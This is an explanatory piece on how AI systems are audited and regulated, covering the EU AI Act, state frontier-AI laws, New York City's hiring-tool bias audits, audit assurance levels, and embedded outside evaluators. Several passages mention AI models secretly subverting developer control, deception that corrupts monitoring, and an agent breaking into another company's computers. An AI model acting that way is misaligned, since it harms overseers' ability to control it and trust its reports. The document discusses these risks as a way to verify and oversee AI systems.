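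Under Article 15, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the developer must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Buyers can then compare products if the developers measured the same thing. But one developer might measure how often its hiring tool agrees with past recruiters, and another how well the people its tool chose did their jobs. A tool that agreed perfectly with biased recruiters would score 100% on the first measure.

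Under Article 43, developers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, including hiring. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the checks those products already need. A hiring tool can therefore carry the EU's CE mark, which indicates compliance, without an independent body having certified it.

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Those standards could still define "appropriate" more exactly. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own approval rules, so it will do little to settle how much assurance a driverless taxi needs.

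The EU's rules for general-purpose models already apply. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. For the most powerful models, the code requires a company to define tiers of risk based largely on what a model can do, to explain which tiers it would accept, and to send its evidence to the EU's AI Office. It also requires an outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

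Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every company following this part of the code must assess. The definition covers manipulating large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. An agent that flattered one man into spending his savings would probably not count, though it might if it did this to a million people.

### Checking a company against its own plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report certain incidents and protect whistleblowers. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law's requirements as flexible, so that companies can fill them in as they establish best practices. This makes it easier for officials to check whether a company follows its framework than whether the framework is good enough. New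 York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit from 2028. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls and its "substantial compliance" with the Act, and the company must publish a redacted report. The audit is mainly verification. If a company promises in its framework to test every new model for knowledge of biological weapons, an auditor can confirm from the records that staff ran the test before release without asking whether the test was any good or whether the public would accept the framework's limits.

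A first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies subject to the audit duty, all of which have revenue above $500 million. Bad publicity may worry them more. From January 2027, a year before the first audits, the Act will also prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* notes. This prohibition applies to unaudited claims and gives companies a reason not to make promises they can't keep.

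California has begun by regulating AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 will require anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws to register from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organisations". Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, but having one may reduce its legal liability for harm, which gives it a reason both to commission an audit and to look for a lenient auditor.

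These arrangements may soon change. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. On 18 November he released a panel's recommendations. Under them, the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Officials could also order an emergency shutdown.

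The state legislature would have to turn most of this into law. The panel considered only catastrophic risk, so its report does not cover automated discrimination or children's mental health. CalMatters reports that some panel members argue a system of qualified auditors would make those harms easier to evaluate later. The methods and institutions could plausibly carry over, but someone would still have to write the requirements.

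### The voluntary accord in Washington

The federal government has no comparable law. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

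Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". A control could meet that standard without preventing harm, for example if it is an alarm designed to sound only after an agent has broken into another company's computers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, though the companies will meet to establish standards.

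Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a loophole and asks who audits the auditors. The gap is real, though she runs a company that sells AI audits and could gain business from stricter rules. Several bills in Congress would require independent audits or evaluations before release. Tam reports in *United States* that none had become law by late November.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

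New York City is unusual in having required the measurement of an ethical property, bias, for several years. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or selects people for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

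The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women:

- Men's selection rate: 120 ÷ 400 = 30%
- Women's selection rate: 66 ÷ 300 = 22%
- Women's impact ratio: 22% ÷ 30% = 0.73

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

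Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer could publish 0.73 and go on using the tool, though other anti-discrimination laws would still apply. The ratio alone can't show why women did worse. The tool might penalise career breaks, or the men who applied might have had more relevant experience.

Chance also affects the ratio. With these numbers, the 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.95, so the audit can't show with confidence that the tool's long-run ratio is below 0.8. The effect of chance is larger in small groups. If the tool selects two of ten applicants from one group, their ratio is 0.67, and selecting one more would raise it to 1. The city's rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless ratios, but the audit can then miss a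 tool that rejects everyone in a small group.

Even so, this requirement is much more exact than "be fair", and anyone with the counts can repeat the calculation. Most of the trouble has been that few employers post audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 reports and 13 notices.

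The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such software. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. An employer that says a recruiter always makes the final decision may conclude that it needs no audit, and an outsider looking at its website can't tell whether the recruiter ever disagrees with the software.

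Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, and that auditors struggled to get data. The companies and auditors therefore decided for themselves much of what the law meant in practice.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied largely on complaints and had received two in about two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

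Rejected applicants can't easily complain about bias because they see only their own results. A woman rejected by a hiring tool doesn't know whether it selected men more often. A regulator that wants to enforce a statistical requirement therefore has to collect the statistics or inspect employers without waiting for complaints.

### How deep an audit goes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, since two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. The levels depend mainly on how much time auditors have, what they are allowed to see and how much they rely on the company's own claims.

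| Level | Duration and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; outside testing of one system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
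| 2: moderate | Months at least; partial access to the workings of key systems, internal records and staff | Negligence, favourable tests picked from a larger set, departures from policy | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or deception that corrupts the monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
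| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

Suppose a company gives auditors three weeks with its public chatbot, and they find that it can't help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 1, that conclusion may be correct but reveal little about the company, which might be running a more capable model internally with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". An audit of OpenAI's released models in early July 2026 could likewise have missed the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal evaluation.

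At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000–$600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million, so the fine alone gives a company little financial reason to pay for a deeper audit than the law requires.

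The higher levels need technology that isn't ready. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would have to account for the company's computing power using records that nobody could alter undetected. At level 4 they would also have to verify the chips, since a company could tamper with the hardware that produces the records. Brundage and colleagues think such checks might eventually be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

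The levels help stop a three-week test from passing as a full inspection. They don't give the probability that a conclusion is right, because nobody yet has a record of how often conclusions at each level turn out to be correct. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out this kind of assessment, so they have an interest in demand for it.

A high assurance level does not make a weak claim stronger. A level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company follows a framework with very low standards, while a level 1 audit could give some evidence about a more important claim.

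### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By December both companies had started, on different terms.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's permission. The company may ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish.

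OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

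Apollo's team of six has four months to assess four claims, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims are much more exact than "the model is aligned", but the one about internal use would be very hard to establish. Suppose OpenAI's staff have run ten million sessions, and Apollo examines 30,000 at random and finds no attempt at subversion. By the 3/n rule, Apollo could be 95% confident that fewer than one session in 10,000 contained an attempt, which would still allow up to 1,000 attempts. The calculation also assumes that Apollo would recognise an attempt, so it depends on the claim about detectability.

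thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But if Apollo learns something from a conversation with an employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. By duration and access, the arrangement resembles level 2 for a few questions about selected models, not for the whole company.

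In mid-2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, TechCentral reports. That authority polices American stockbrokers with industry funding and government oversight. AI companies would fund the new body, but most of its board would be independent. It would test frontier models for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become a condition of selling in the United States.

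A common body would stop companies from choosing the easiest examiner, and a published protocol would let everyone see the test. But 30 days allows only roughly a level 1 assessment, and a test before release comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. Tom Wheeler, a former head of America's communications regulator, also objects to the voluntary stage, because without penalties the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Amodei would instead give a federal agency the power to block a model.

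### Who pays the auditor

Most of these schemes let the company pay its examiner. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

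The consultancy Accenture is Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture's staff may be scrupulous, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a favourable report reflects the evidence or the partnership.

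Refusing payment helps an evaluator stay independent. METR says it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also published unfavourable findings, including that Anthropic's 2026 report on the risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access, and one of METR's staff told California's senate about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

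Two proposed remedies would address both money and access. Companies and governments could pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed, or state officials could assign an auditor to each company, as California's panel suggests considering. Assignment is the stronger remedy, because an auditor that criticised one company could expect the state to assign it to another. It would work only if the law also required companies to admit their assigned auditors.

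### What auditors may see and say

An honest auditor can still reach a misleading conclusion if the company decides what the auditor sees. Before releasing an open model, OpenAI ran experiments to find out whether someone could retrain it to be dangerous, and METR (2025) reviewed them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, the scope was deliberately narrow, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. METR disclosed these limits, so readers can discount the result, but they can't know what a wider review would have found.

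The embedded arrangements of late 2026 are a clear improvement on those terms. Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, since a leaked model could do more harm than the audit prevents. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on secure devices, and that they draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would often do better to refuse.

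Even an auditor with access to every document would face the limits on testing described earlier. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings in which evaluators tested the model.

### A profession that barely exists

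Illinois requires auditors with proven expertise in frontier models but has no licence or register for them. The Korea Times opinion article *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) argues that the profession the law describes doesn't exist. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls but lack experience of frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that experience, but many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, also says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

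A shortage could make audits worse than useless if it leads to superficial reports that reassure people. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in Jefferson Public Radio's report that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to satisfy the law. New York's hiring law offers some support for that concern.

The Korea Times article argues in reply that professions usually grow up around a demand for them. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical goods, because fires were common and nobody could rely on the makers' assurances. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark is still in use. After the stock market crash of 1929, American securities laws created a steady demand for independent accountants. But no test of a language model is as conclusive as trying to set a toaster on fire in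 a laboratory. More auditors would help with the first task in Illinois, comparing records with promises, much sooner than they would help with judging the model.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, makes the broader case for starting anyway. It describes an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 responds by trusting companies to design their own safeguards, requiring them to disclose evidence, and giving public bodies ways to verify their claims. Officials can then use what they learn to write better rules.

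Regulators have good reason to require disclosure and incident reports now, since both are useful even before anyone agrees on a test. They provide less assurance that developers' claims are true. SB 53 requires no audit, so California currently relies more on trust than on verification, and the report says the state must strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including one who went to Anthropic and an adviser who went to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves and says the contributors did their work on it beforehand.

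### Findings that go out of date

Suppose a developer releases a new version of its agent every two months and has one version audited each year. Five of the year's six versions then reach the public unaudited. The audited version can also change in use, so the auditor's statement about its behaviour may be out of date within weeks, even if it was accurate when made.

Frequent new versions of an agent are less of a problem for Illinois's annual audit, because it concerns the company's procedures. A rule that two senior staff must approve each release may stay the same through six versions, and a yearly check could show whether people follow it. But an agent's behaviour can change between versions, so a claim that it doesn't pressure its users needs evidence about the current version.

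The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes that the developer planned and documented in the first assessment. This is sensible if the plan is narrow, such as retraining a hiring tool each month and checking that its error rates stay within stated limits. A plan stating only that the tool will "continue to improve" should not qualify. Certificates issued by outside bodies can last up to four years for uses listed in the Act and five for regulated products, far longer than most language models stay in service.

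Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses automatically if any condition is no longer met. A certificate for the bill-paying agent might name the model version, the tools it can use and the payment limit of £100. If the developer raised the limit to £1,000, the certificate would lapse, and the developer would have to restore the £100 limit or stop the agent from paying bills until somebody had checked the change.
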